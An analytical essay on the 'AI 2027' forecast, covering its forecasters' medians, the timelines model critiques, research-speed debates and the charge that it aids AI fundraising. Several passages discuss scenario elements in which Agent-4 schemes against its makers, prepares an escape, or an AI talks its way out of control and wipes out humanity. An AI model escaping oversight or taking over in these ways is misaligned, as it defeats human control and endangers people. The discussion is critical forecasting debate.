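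Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute whom the team had interviewed early on, later wrote that the title traded credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. He hadn't objected before the launch, because he didn't expect it to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected then, and that "AI 2027" hadn't been his own top choice.

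### What the authors believed on publication day

By April 2025 the scenario's timeline was earlier than any of its forecasters' median estimates. The figures below are the forecasters' overall judgements, which allow for factors the models left out.

| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | Median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The story itself | March 2027 | mid-2027 |
| Kokotajlo | no separate figure at launch | 2028 |
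| Jurkovic | 2028 | second half of 2028 |
| Lifland | 2030 | about 2031 |
| FutureSearch, a forecasting company | 2033 | none given |

Jurkovic's date for AGI comes from a reply, apparently his, to the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The post had named him as perhaps the only person on the project who expected events to move as fast as the story. He answered that he didn't expect them to move that fast either, though the story's progression was close to the path he thought most likely. FutureSearch's forecast was later because it had a different view of what it would take to build a superhuman coder, which Schwarz set out separately in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Alexander gave no individual figures for Larsen, Dean or himself, and wrote only that the other members of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

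The team considered moving the story back a year. Kokotajlo said they left it alone because a rewrite would have taken a lot of time and wouldn't really have changed the implications. They would have rewritten it, he said, if the modelling had convinced them that 2027 wasn't plausible. Alexander said at launch that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change".

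I doubt the point about implications. If the story ran a year later, the Oversight Committee would vote in October 2028, weeks before a presidential election. With a campaign under way and a leaked memo about an uncontrollable AI on the front page, the White House might well choose differently. The work involved was a real reason to keep the date, but readers learn nothing about AI from it.

### Mode and median

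The better defence of the date is that 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year. A forecast's median, the year by which the probability reaches 50 per cent, can fall well after the mode, as this invented forecast for the arrival of AGI shows.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 10% | 14% |
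| 2027 | 18% | 32% |
| 2028 | 14% | 46% |
| 2029 | 11% | 57% |
| Later, or never | 43% | |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. The median is 2029, because that is when the running total passes 50 per cent. The forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing that AGI is about twice as likely to come after 2027 as by the end of that year.

Forecasts of AGI tend to have a long tail of late dates because AGI could arrive much later than expected but not much earlier. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, and his 80 per cent range ran from 2026, four years before the median, to beyond 2050, more than twenty years after it.

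The mode also gives little information about the rest of a forecast. If the invented chances for 2025 and 2026 rise to 6 and 16 per cent, and the extra 8 points come from the years after 2029, the mode is still 2027 but the median moves to 2028. Two people can therefore agree on the most likely year and disagree about how urgent the problem is.

Some of the team may not have considered 2027 the single most likely year. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote only that all the model-based forecasts placed it among the most likely years for a superhuman coder. Lifland told Filan that nearly everyone on the team ranked 2027 as the most likely year or close to it. Alexander suggested at launch that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

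A year in a forecast's title normally means that the forecasters expect the event in that year, or at least think it more likely than not by then. Kokotajlo's median was later than 2027. He had put it in the first footnote and mentioned it to the New York Times, and he said afterwards that he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it. Lifland thought the name was one reason so many readers fixed on the date, and said some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median. The team added a clarifying note to the website in November 2025, and two months later conceded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they hadn't reported their old medians "very prominently".

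## The authors' case for a specific scenario, and the debate it drew in 2025

The authors had several reasons for being specific, none of which depended on 2027 being the right year. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a Lawfare podcast episode recorded less than two weeks after launch, covers most of them. Kokotajlo said anyone could look up estimates of when AGI would arrive, rival definitions of it, and essays for and against involving the government, but he couldn't find a concrete story of how it would all fit together. He wanted people to keep extrapolating trends and making bets, and to use scenarios to check whether the pieces made sense together.

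### What the writer learns

Kokotajlo believes that people can hold a vague picture of the future without noticing that it contradicts itself. He and Lifland had seen this in workshops, where they gave people a couple of hours to write down how they thought the next few decades of AI would go. Several participants described the advances they expected soon, then wrote something like "dot, dot, dot" and put superintelligence 15 years later. When they looked at the gap, they couldn't say what would happen in those years, and they moved their forecasts earlier.

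The exercise exposed a gap in their thinking, but shortening the forecast is only one way to fix it. Most delays come from things nobody put in the plan, and a writer who can't name an obstacle will tend to leave out the time it would take. Max Harms, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher who wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027*, compared the team's method to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time. Builders who plan this way usually finish late. Scenario writing is probably better for working out how one event leads to another than for estimating how long each will take.

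Kokotajlo's own examples fit that pattern. When jasmi.news asked what he had learned from writing AI 2027, he described a trailing company that starts to want regulation, and an AI-built lie detector that lets two governments verify a treaty. An engineer might have listed lie detectors as a useful invention and a diplomat might have listed verification as an obstacle to a treaty, but someone had to play through the events to see that the invention could arrive just when the diplomats needed it. The insight about companies also depends on timing, because a company's attitude to safety rules can look fixed until someone asks what it would want if it were two months behind.

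Neither example came from writing the published text, and both are only hypotheses. Nobody has a reliable lie detector yet, and a government that failed the test would have a strong incentive to dispute the machine's accuracy.

### Where two stories part

The second argument is that two people who each write a dated scenario, even a single page, can compare them and find the point where they diverge. Kokotajlo gave the example of two people who agree about the next three years, after which one expects an intelligence explosion and the other a gradual transformation of the economy. They then know what to argue about and roughly when they will find out who was right. At one workshop the organisers printed everyone's scenario and taped them to a wall in order from fastest to slowest, so that people could walk along it and compare.

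Harms used AI 2027 as one of the two stories. He went through it month by month and wrote down where his own expectations differed. He fully agreed with the chapters on mid-2025 and late 2026, and disagreed with many of the others.

| Date | AI 2027 | What Harms expected |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | One American company leads, with rivals 3 to 9 months behind | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together |
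| February 2027 | China steals the weights of Agent-2 | China steals ideas about algorithms but doesn't spend its spies on the weights |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, the superhuman coder, arrives | Companies begin to use models of this level around June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 arrives | Models of this level finish training around the end of the year |
| October 2027 | Agent-4 makes no attempt to escape while the committee decides its fate | Agent-4 has read AI 2027, foresees the committee and prepares a way out |

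The most useful disagreement is about the leading company. Harms thought rivals would stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and because spies steal secrets. The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability once AI research sped up. Whether one company pulls ahead therefore depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, which readers could easily have missed while arguing about "OpenBrain".

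Harms called most of his objections quibbles and said that none of them changed the overall picture, since he also thought AI would probably end in catastrophe. The method worked well in this exchange, where both sides already agreed on almost everything important.

### Claims that someone can check

Dates also make a forecaster accountable. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that people avoid writing scenarios partly because nobody can criticise them later for a forecast they never wrote down. He expected 2027 to be "a mess" for his team, with critics collecting everything it had got wrong. Harms expected some unlikely event to slow things down and people to then call the scenario too fast, and he thought the authors should have warned of this more prominently.

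Kokotajlo held more optimistic people to the same standard. He complained that "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei about the benefits of powerful AI, had no dates and assumed that the AI would do what people wanted. OpenAI's Sam Altman had published a dated forecast on the day of the interview, but he didn't explain how to make the AI safe or who would control it. Kokotajlo thought the slowdown ending of AI 2027 was the most detailed positive vision of an AI future, because the optimists hadn't written a detailed one.

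A small disagreement over public opinion shows how a specific prediction can be checked. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought the scenario underestimated how angry the public would be about AI systems that can hack on their own. AI 2027 predicts that in 2027, while these abilities are still mostly secret, only 4 per cent of Americans will name AI when Gallup asks them for the country's most important problem. The AI Futures Project stood by the figure and pointed out that climate change had scored 1 per cent the month before.

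But a scenario contains many claims, and the easiest to check are rarely the most important. If AI scores 9 per cent in the poll, the forecasters will have misjudged the public, but the result will not show whether Agent-4 would scheme against its makers.

### Readers

The authors also hoped that a story would reach people whom technical papers don't. By their count, almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks and 166,000 watched one long interview about it. Lifland had forecast the reception, and Twitter views came in at about the 70th or 75th percentile of his range, somewhat better than he expected.

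Finding out what those readers learned is harder. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that he had no single lesson in mind. Someone who thought superhuman AI was science fiction might see a path to it for the first time, while an OpenAI employee who had always expected it might start to worry about a chief executive controlling it. Someone who already worried about that might realise that engineers can't simply read a neural network's goals. These effects are plausible, but he was describing the feedback he received, and people who finish a long scenario and write to its authors are not typical readers.

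Frazier, a law professor, listened to much of AI 2027 on his runs and found it far more accessible than the usual technical report. That accessibility worried critics. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) suggested in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the scenario went viral because it combined a compelling story with research that looked rigorous. The story and the research made each other more convincing, whether or not the research was sound.

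### The price of detail

Jasmine Sun liked the format, but she raised the main objection to it when she interviewed Kokotajlo for jasmi.news. Even if each event in a long story sounds reasonable, the chance that all of them happen is low, and readers can't tell from the story how low it is.

The same multiplication lowered the odds of Kokotajlo's 2021 story, and it can make a scenario unlikely even when every step in it is likely. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that the whole scenario happens is about 33 per cent with five steps, 11 per cent with ten and 1 per cent with twenty.

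Readers don't naturally do this multiplication, and detail can make a scenario seem more likely to them, not less. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In their best-known experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination as a student. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

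Another of their experiments is closer to AI 2027. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two powers then to suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its question required an extra event. The invasion gave a reason for the break, and an event with a reason is easier to imagine. AI 2027 gives reasons throughout. Agent-2 explains how Agent-3 comes about, and the theft of the weights explains the race. Researchers could test the effect by giving one group the bare claim about 2027 and another group the story.

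Kokotajlo accepted the arithmetic, telling jasmi.news that the chance of this exact scenario happening was "extremely small" and that every added claim made it smaller. But he expected broad similarities between the story and what really happens, and those don't depend on every detail being right. Suppose that only three of the ten steps are necessary for the ending: AI learns to do AI research, progress then accelerates, and the AI ends up with goals nobody intended. If each still has an 80 per cent chance, the ending has about a 51 per cent chance by this route alone, even if the other seven steps, such as China stealing the weights, never happen.

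The 11 per cent is therefore a much better guide to the likelihood of the plot than to the danger. The calculation is also easy to abuse, because a critic can make the forecast look worse without any new evidence by splitting one step into two and giving each part 80 per cent. Still, the authors chose the details, and a reader has no simple way to tell which ones the conclusion needs.

Kokotajlo's other reply was that AI 2027 is one branch of a tree, and that readers who can see many branches won't mistake one for a certainty. The two published endings do little to help with this. They share every event up to October 2027, so they convey doubt about the outcome but not about the date. The AI Futures Project knew this, and said in a funding appeal on the website Manifund that it was especially keen to add an ending with longer timelines, to show that it wasn't confident of AGI by 2027 or soon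 after. But it gave new endings only a 25 to 50 per cent chance of becoming a priority.

A reader named Yitzi wrote one such branch, "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline", in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. The AI Futures Project agreed that this could happen and said that such shocks were partly why its median dates were later than 2027. Harms made a similar point when he called AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth".

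AI 2027 also has the superhuman coder arrive in a specific month, March, which hides how wide the underlying estimates are. The magazine Inference pointed this out in its review, using the team's own research paper. An AI with good test scores still has to acquire several further abilities to become a superhuman coder, and Lifland had estimated how long each would take. His 80 per cent range was two weeks to 18 months for one of them, and one month to four years for becoming fast and cheap enough.

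### Prizes, bets and a thin contest

To encourage disagreement, the authors offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 to anyone who changed the authors' minds about an important forecast enough that it would have altered the story, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. They also offered to bet against people who disagreed.

The AI Futures Project announced the first two bets a few weeks after launch. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI would reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. The terms suited Kokotajlo better than Lifland, because Kokotajlo had told Lawfare that his 50 per cent date was early 2028, whereas Lifland's median was 2030.

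The other bet is better evidence of the team's confidence. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, as judged by a panel of forecasters and AI systems as of April 2028. Kulveit pays $800 if the new scenario does at least as well and receives $100 if it doesn't, so the team gains on average if AI 2027 has more than a one-in-nine chance of matching the old post. The announcement includes a joke that the odds are "criminal" and amount to giving Kulveit money, so whoever wrote that line thought the chance was lower than one in nine. It was probably Alexander, since Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging And AMA* lists the announcement among the posts he wrote or co-wrote. The stakes would have surprised readers who took the scenario as a confident prediction.

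The team complained that most of the bets it was offered were about the same question, whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and it didn't want to bet on that repeatedly. It asked instead for conditional bets on what would follow if the explosion happened. A sceptic has little reason to take one, because he expects the condition to fail and the bet to be void.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news in mid-2025 that about 15 people had entered the contest for alternative scenarios and that most of the entries were very weak. In one, life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global government. He faulted both on plausibility. He wanted to see more work like Rudolf Laine's "A History of the Future", one of three older scenarios that the contest announcement had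 named as good enough for the prize.

The low turnout weakens the reply that more branches will correct false certainty, because somebody has to write them and AI 2027 had set a daunting example. Sun told Kokotajlo that she had neither the time nor the expertise to produce a comparable scenario. He answered that people could start with a three-hour exercise or write a new branch from any point in AI 2027 they disagreed with. That is good advice for learning, but a scenario written in three hours was unlikely to win a prize for quality. He most wanted scenarios at least a tenth as detailed as AI 2027 from optimists at the AI companies, who had little time to write them.

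Critics were much more willing to attack particular parts of the forecast. When Lawfare raised Ali Farhadi's complaint that the scenario lacked a scientific basis, Kokotajlo asked whether anyone could point to something "remotely as good" and invited Farhadi to write his own. This is a fair challenge to someone who prefers another forecast, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because the best available forecast may still be a bad one.

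### The timelines model

In June 2025, Titotal published a critique of the models behind the date, concentrating on the one built on METR's task lengths. That model started from 15-minute tasks, which AI completed 80 per cent of the time, and ran until AI could handle the tasks of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic estimated that those tasks would take a human a month and a half of work, while Lifland estimated ten years.

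The forecasters gave about 40 per cent weight to each of two ways of projecting the trend. In one, the task length doubles at a steady rate. In the other, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and an AI needs 16 doublings to get from 15 minutes to about eight years of working time. The second row starts the AI at a task length a thousand times shorter, which adds ten doublings.

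| Starting task length | Time needed if every doubling takes five months | Time needed if each doubling is 10 per cent quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80 months | 41 months |
| 1 second | 130 months | 47 months |

The weaker AI needs an extra 50 months if the doublings are steady but only six if they accelerate, because by the time it gets to the extra doublings they take almost no time. The accelerating curve reaches an infinite task length after 50 months, wherever it starts. Peter Johnson had raised this problem in the first weeks, saying even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years under the model. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty" way that didn't work for arbitrary starting points. It still thought the acceleration was real for today's systems, and it said it relied more on its other model, which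 depended much less on the acceleration.

Titotal went further than Johnson. He found little justification for the shape of the accelerating curve, since many different curves are "faster than exponential". Two of them could fit all the historical data closely, yet by 2030 one would reach an infinite task length and the other a task length of only a few months. The simulations also treated the starting figure of 15 minutes as exact, although METR had published wide error bars. In addition, the write-up misdescribed parts of the code. He thought most of his objections also applied to an updated version Lifland released on 8 June.

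Lifland had read the critique before publication to check it for factual errors. He accepted some points and agreed to correct the write-up, but did not change his view of the method. He defended the model as the "least bad" one available, and argued that publishing it let others see his reasoning and improve on it. Researchers in titotal's field expect a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data before anyone bases decisions on it. No model of AGI's arrival has either, so their underlying disagreement was about what to do until one does.

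The critique showed that the model gave little information about the date to anyone who didn't already believe that progress would accelerate, a belief that had also led the authors to the date. It didn't show that 2027 was wrong. Others had noticed the weak point without seeing how serious it was. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, came from someone who had earlier run the team's code with the chance of accelerating doublings set to about zero because those doublings looked suspicious.

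The critics could find the fault because the authors had published the code, the parameters and each forecaster's estimates. They couldn't have found it if the team had said only that AGI might arrive around 2027. But many more people read the story than the exchange about the model, and the story didn't change.

### How much faster research would go

A second technical argument was about progress after the superhuman coder arrives. In its paper on takeoff, the team estimated that human researchers alone would need about a hundred years to reach superintelligence. The story gets there in about a year. Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, called this a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI can't speed up 1 per cent of the work, the whole job can never go more than 100 times faster, however fast the rest gets done. For the 250-times speed-up that the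 story reaches in November 2027, the part AI can't speed up must be no more than 0.4 per cent. Newman thought at least one part of AI research would probably be hard to speed up.

The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. By that stage in the story, the AI is better than the best human researchers at everything they do, so by definition none of their work is left for slower humans. Greenblatt imagined copying the thousand best mathematicians a billion times each and running them at a thousand times human speed. Mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times faster. But AI researchers need chips for experiments, whereas mathematicians need little except thought. Greenblatt told Newman that the debate should focus on this need for chips.

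Inference's review had argued in detail that adding AI programmers would mostly leave more experiments waiting for the same chips. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder and has about 5 million top-end chips for experiments, or 25 per copy. Results from small experiments often fail to hold at larger scale, so companies test an idea at many sizes before they trust it, and each test can take days or weeks. The review quoted the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's estimate that Google's Gemini project would go perhaps five times faster with ten times as much computing power.

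The Inference reviewer expected a superhuman coder to make research between 20 per cent and three times faster, whereas in AI 2027 it quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress. He compared two laboratories, each with 1,000 human researchers. One has 6 million chips for experiments and 33,300 automated coders, and the other has 5 million chips and 200,000 coders. He would bet on the first. Greenblatt would probably ask how well each laboratory chose its experiments, because he thought far better judgement could make the same chips more than a hundred times as useful.

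The scenario's detail helped the debate a great deal. At first people could only say that an intelligence explosion sounded too fast, but by the end they were arguing about how much good judgement can substitute for computing power. AI companies could measure this, at least partly, by giving some teams more AI labour and others more computing power.

Some disputes also narrowed once they were put in numbers. The analyst Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15 to 17 per cent or more, and worried that this would disrupt the timeline. The AI Futures Project accepted his figure but pointed out that the largest AI training runs were growing about fourfold a year, so a 17 per cent setback would mean a delay of about six weeks. A recession that frightened off investors would be more serious, though the team thought even this would only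 slow the exponential growth for a while.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that companies would have to sell useful products widely to keep attracting the investment that progress needs, and that selling them would use up chips and provoke a political backlash. The team's answer depended on a fast intelligence explosion. If it takes only about a year, private demonstrations to investors could keep the money coming, but if it takes five years, Leicht's objection becomes much stronger.

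### Defence in the last chapter

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said that he expected superhuman AI later than 2027, but he mostly set the dates aside and argued from the story's own assumptions. The story's dashboard shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet in the race ending a biological attack wipes out humanity a year later. Buterin objected that the leading AI's powers grow greatly while everyone else's ability to defend themselves barely improves. If one AI can cover the prairies with factories, he argued, the second-best AI can put filters and sensors in the world's buildings.

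For the biological attack, he estimated that better air filtering and ventilation might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they would cut the spread by a factor of about 18, which he thought would be enough to stop even measles. He was more optimistic than most experts about computer security, because developers with a superhuman bug-finder would find the faults before releasing the software. To protect people from a manipulative AI, he wanted everyone to have a loyal AI of their own that was only slightly less clever.

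Buterin's defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing. But he admitted that they need local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control, systems it can't simply hack, and a public that it hasn't persuaded to drop its guard. In the race ending, all three are gone. Once the jointly designed AI runs both superpowers, no independent second-best system is left to install the filters. Buterin's argument is a better guide to what people should do before that point. He concluded that spreading AI abilities widely may be safer than building one dominant system, however well-behaved, though he still favoured slowing down and making the laboratories more transparent.

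He could compare a cure for cancer in 2029 with an undetected plague in 2030 because AI 2027 gave dates for both. An outline that said only that a superintelligence could defeat humanity would have given him no such details to compare.

Detail was less helpful in arguments about what Agent-4 would do. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 does nothing in the slowdown ending when the committee catches it and locks the memory its copies share, since such a capable system should have seen this coming. Kokotajlo called it a good objection that he had considered before publication. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, that the committee might act out of its sight, or that trying to escape earlier might have been too risky. He also pointed out that the race ending already shows an AI talking its way out of trouble. Any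 of these explanations could be true, but they only show that the story is consistent. No measurement or trend could settle the matter in 2025, so the exact date and the named committee did not help answer how a smarter system would behave when cornered.

### The agreement with "AI as Normal Technology"

The authors' most prominent opponents, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month. The essay argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new tools. Members of the two teams debated three times. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* then called their main disagreement "paradigmatic". It predicted that AI would start improving itself within two to ten years, and said that this would overturn any argument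 about what AI couldn't do.

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, attended a two-day workshop and looked for near-term predictions on which the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the two teams published in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

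It lists eleven points of agreement. Both teams expected AI to reach or pass expert scores on most existing tests soon, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Neither would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Both teams thought that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything at least as well as the best humans, would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI 2027 authors agreed to this "only barely", having moved their median dates later since April. Both teams also wanted outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers and no AI control over critical systems, and both thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

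Narayanan and Kapoor still disagreed with Kokotajlo and his co-authors about how far a test score predicts useful work. They expected people to go on outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They thought that strong AGI, if it came, would need long experience in the real world, which would slow its development. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought that a company could develop it largely by automating its own research. They considered it essential to give strong AGI the right goals, because they expected every other means of control to fail against it. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other means.

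The month-by-month detail of AI 2027 separated its authors from critics such as Harms and the Inference reviewer, who shared much of their picture of how AI research works and could dispute particular numbers. It did little to clarify the most important disagreements, such as the one with Narayanan and Kapoor. They rejected the authors' picture of AI research, so the two sides could expect much the same from the next few years for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, explained that a middle ground was hard to find partly because people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

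Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself. That gave the two camps a potential test, but according to AI 2027, little time would be left to act on the result by then. At the end of 2025 the two teams were working together on measurements that could show earlier which of their two expected futures was unfolding.

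## The charge that AI 2027 helps AI companies raise money and hurry

Narayanan and Kapoor thought the forecast was wrong. Other critics worried about its effect on readers, an objection that would hold even if every date proved right. AI companies need billions of dollars for chips and data centres, and investors are more willing to invest if they believe AGI is close. These critics argued that AI 2027 therefore helps the companies it warns about to raise money and move faster.

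### Marcus's version

After Vice President Vance said he had read the forecast, Gary Marcus wrote an essay, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, in which he called such texts "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He agreed with much of what the authors wanted. He thought people were too passive about AI and said it would be great if the scenario helped to produce American laws on AI's risks, but he expected the opposite result. He argued that the companies want the public to think AGI is imminent so that they can raise "astoundingly large amounts of money". He thought their own arguments that it is imminent were badly flawed, and that people stop looking at the flaws when outsiders with a gift for storytelling make the same claim.

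He also thought that such stories make superintelligence seem inevitable and today's companies seem the only ones able to build it. He would have preferred more research into transparent kinds of AI, perhaps through the international project he had suggested in 2017, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Marcus first wrote that AI 2027 was "probably" speeding up the race, and a few lines later stated it as a fact. He named no investor the scenario had persuaded and no pitch that used it. His picture of Sam Altman laughing all the way to the bank was a joke. In a later post, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he guessed that Altman "probably lapped every minute of it".

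Marcus also thought the forecast had almost no chance of coming true. He gave each of eight necessary steps a 5 per cent chance, which he considered absurdly generous, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion for the whole story. If he is right, companies that hurry because of AI 2027 mostly waste money that could have gone to better research. The charge is more serious if Kokotajlo and his co-authors are right, because those companies would then be shortening the time left to prevent a catastrophe.

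### What OpenAI needs investors to believe

A blogger writing as SE Gyges made a more detailed case in August 2025, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Gyges started with OpenAI's accounts. The company took in $3.7 billion in 2024 and spent about $9 billion. It expected to lose $8 billion in 2025 and was raising $40 billion, which would last five years at that rate of loss. Gyges thought OpenAI had roughly another $10 billion in cash, enough for a little over a year, but it also owed Microsoft a fifth of its future revenue and had signed large contracts for data centres. Unless something changed, it would run out of money by about 2030.

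Gyges didn't think chatbots could close the gap. Competitors offered similar models at similar prices, so OpenAI couldn't charge much more, and it couldn't cut research spending without falling behind. Investors would have to believe that future research would earn far more than anything OpenAI then sold. Gyges found that belief, and several others useful to OpenAI, in the plot of AI 2027.

| What OpenAI would want an investor to believe, according to Gyges | What happens in AI 2027 |
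|---|---|
| It will stay ahead of its competitors | Other American companies are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain |
| Better research will earn far more than today's products | OpenBrain automates its research and then sells an AI that can do most office work |
| The profits will come before the cash runs out | In October 2027, OpenBrain has revenue of $191 billion a year and is worth $8 trillion |
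| The government will be on its side | In the slowdown ending, the President makes five rivals sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain |

The blogger Gyges said that anyone trying to sell OpenAI to a trusting investor could read AI 2027 aloud. Gyges did not claim that its authors had taken money or lied. Kokotajlo had spent years at OpenAI, where everyone thought about how to win the race and collected reasons to believe that the company's technology was valuable. Gyges thought he had kept those assumptions when he left, even though he had quarrelled with the company over safety. For instance, the forecast relies on tests of AI research skills. OpenAI would like high scores on such tests to predict useful research very well, but nobody knows how well they do.

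A reader who had known Kokotajlo before he joined OpenAI called the charge ridiculous. The reader said that Kokotajlo already held broadly similar views then, that most of the main authors had never worked at a company trying to build AGI, and that Kokotajlo had been willing to give up millions of dollars in OpenAI shares. Kokotajlo's 2021 post supports the first point. Gyges replied that Kokotajlo might well have expected AI to improve itself before 2022, but not by this particular route, in which one company follows a strategy very like OpenAI's.

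The reply has some force, because the assumption of a clear leader is one of the weaker parts of the story. Harms, who shares the authors' fears and had no OpenAI strategy to defend, also expected the leading companies to stay close together. But OpenAI's pitch and AI 2027 could resemble each other simply because both come from people who expect AI to automate AI research. The resemblance also doesn't show what effect publication had, since a scenario could help OpenAI raise money, or fail to, whether or not OpenAI had influenced it.

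AI 2027 also has obvious drawbacks as a pitch to investors. In the race ending, everyone dies, including the investors. In the slowdown ending, a committee that includes government officials controls the technology, and shareholders in the five trailing companies lose most of what they paid for. An executive would have to quote the scenario selectively and claim that his own company was the future OpenBrain. That claim fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which Marcus also named.

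### Belief, money and speed

The charge holds only if the story convinces people that AGI is near, the belief brings in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the money makes companies faster or less careful. Critics tend to assert all three claims at once, but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

Investors' belief in AGI is the hardest factor to attribute to AI 2027, because OpenAI's largest new investor already held it. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, led the $40 billion round and had already invested $2.2 billion since September 2024. In its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, SoftBank said its mission was to build superintelligence and described OpenAI as the partner closest to AGI. AI 2027 could hardly have made SoftBank keener, but it could have influenced smaller investors, lenders and employees paid partly in shares, whose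 views are much less visible.

There is better evidence that belief in AGI brings in money. SoftBank gave AGI as a reason for investing, and OpenAI titled its announcement *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). But investors had ordinary reasons to be interested too, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The terms also protected SoftBank in ways unrelated to AGI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*, SoftBank would pay $10 billion in mid-April and the other $30 billion in December, provided that OpenAI had become a for-profit company by the end of the year.

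OpenAI itself linked the money to speed, saying the funding would let it push research further and add computing power. When SoftBank finished paying, Altman said that SoftBank's leadership and scale "help us move faster", according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank lifts OpenAI stake to 11% with US$41bil investment* (2025).

How much faster a company moves depends on how much extra money it raises. The arithmetic that converted the cost of tariffs into a delay of weeks can also convert extra money into time gained. If a company's computing power grows fourfold a year, having 10 per cent more today puts it 25 days ahead. The table assumes that all the extra money goes into computing power for training.

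| Extra money because of AI 2027 | Amount on a $40 billion round | How much sooner a training run of a given size can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $0.4 billion | 3 days |
| 5 per cent | $2 billion | 13 days |
| 10 per cent | $4 billion | 25 days |
| 25 per cent | $10 billion | 59 days |

Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. Even 5 per cent would be a very large effect for one website, so the likely effect on speed is small. But the authors can't treat a few weeks as trivial, because in their hopeful ending two or three extra months make the difference between keeping and losing control of superintelligence.

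The claim that more money makes companies cut corners has less support. A richer company can afford more safety researchers and longer tests, but it can also start its next model sooner, and its rivals may then hurry to keep up. Which happens depends on what the company's leaders want and how close the rivals are, and we can't learn either from the size of a funding round.

### Would they have done it anyway?

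In the mid-2025 interview on jasmi.news, Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo whether AI 2027 could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. She suggested that AI models might read it in their training data and learn to behave like its villains, or that technology executives might try to build what a dark story describes. Kokotajlo dismissed the concern about training data. He said an AI that would take over because it had read stories about takeovers would be unsafe to use even if its makers removed the stories.

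He took the other worry seriously. It kept him up at night "a bit", and his view of the risk was close to Marcus's. He feared that AI companies would put AI 2027 in their "investor pitch deck to raise more money to then go faster". He also thought they would probably cite it to excuse cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or to a less careful competitor.

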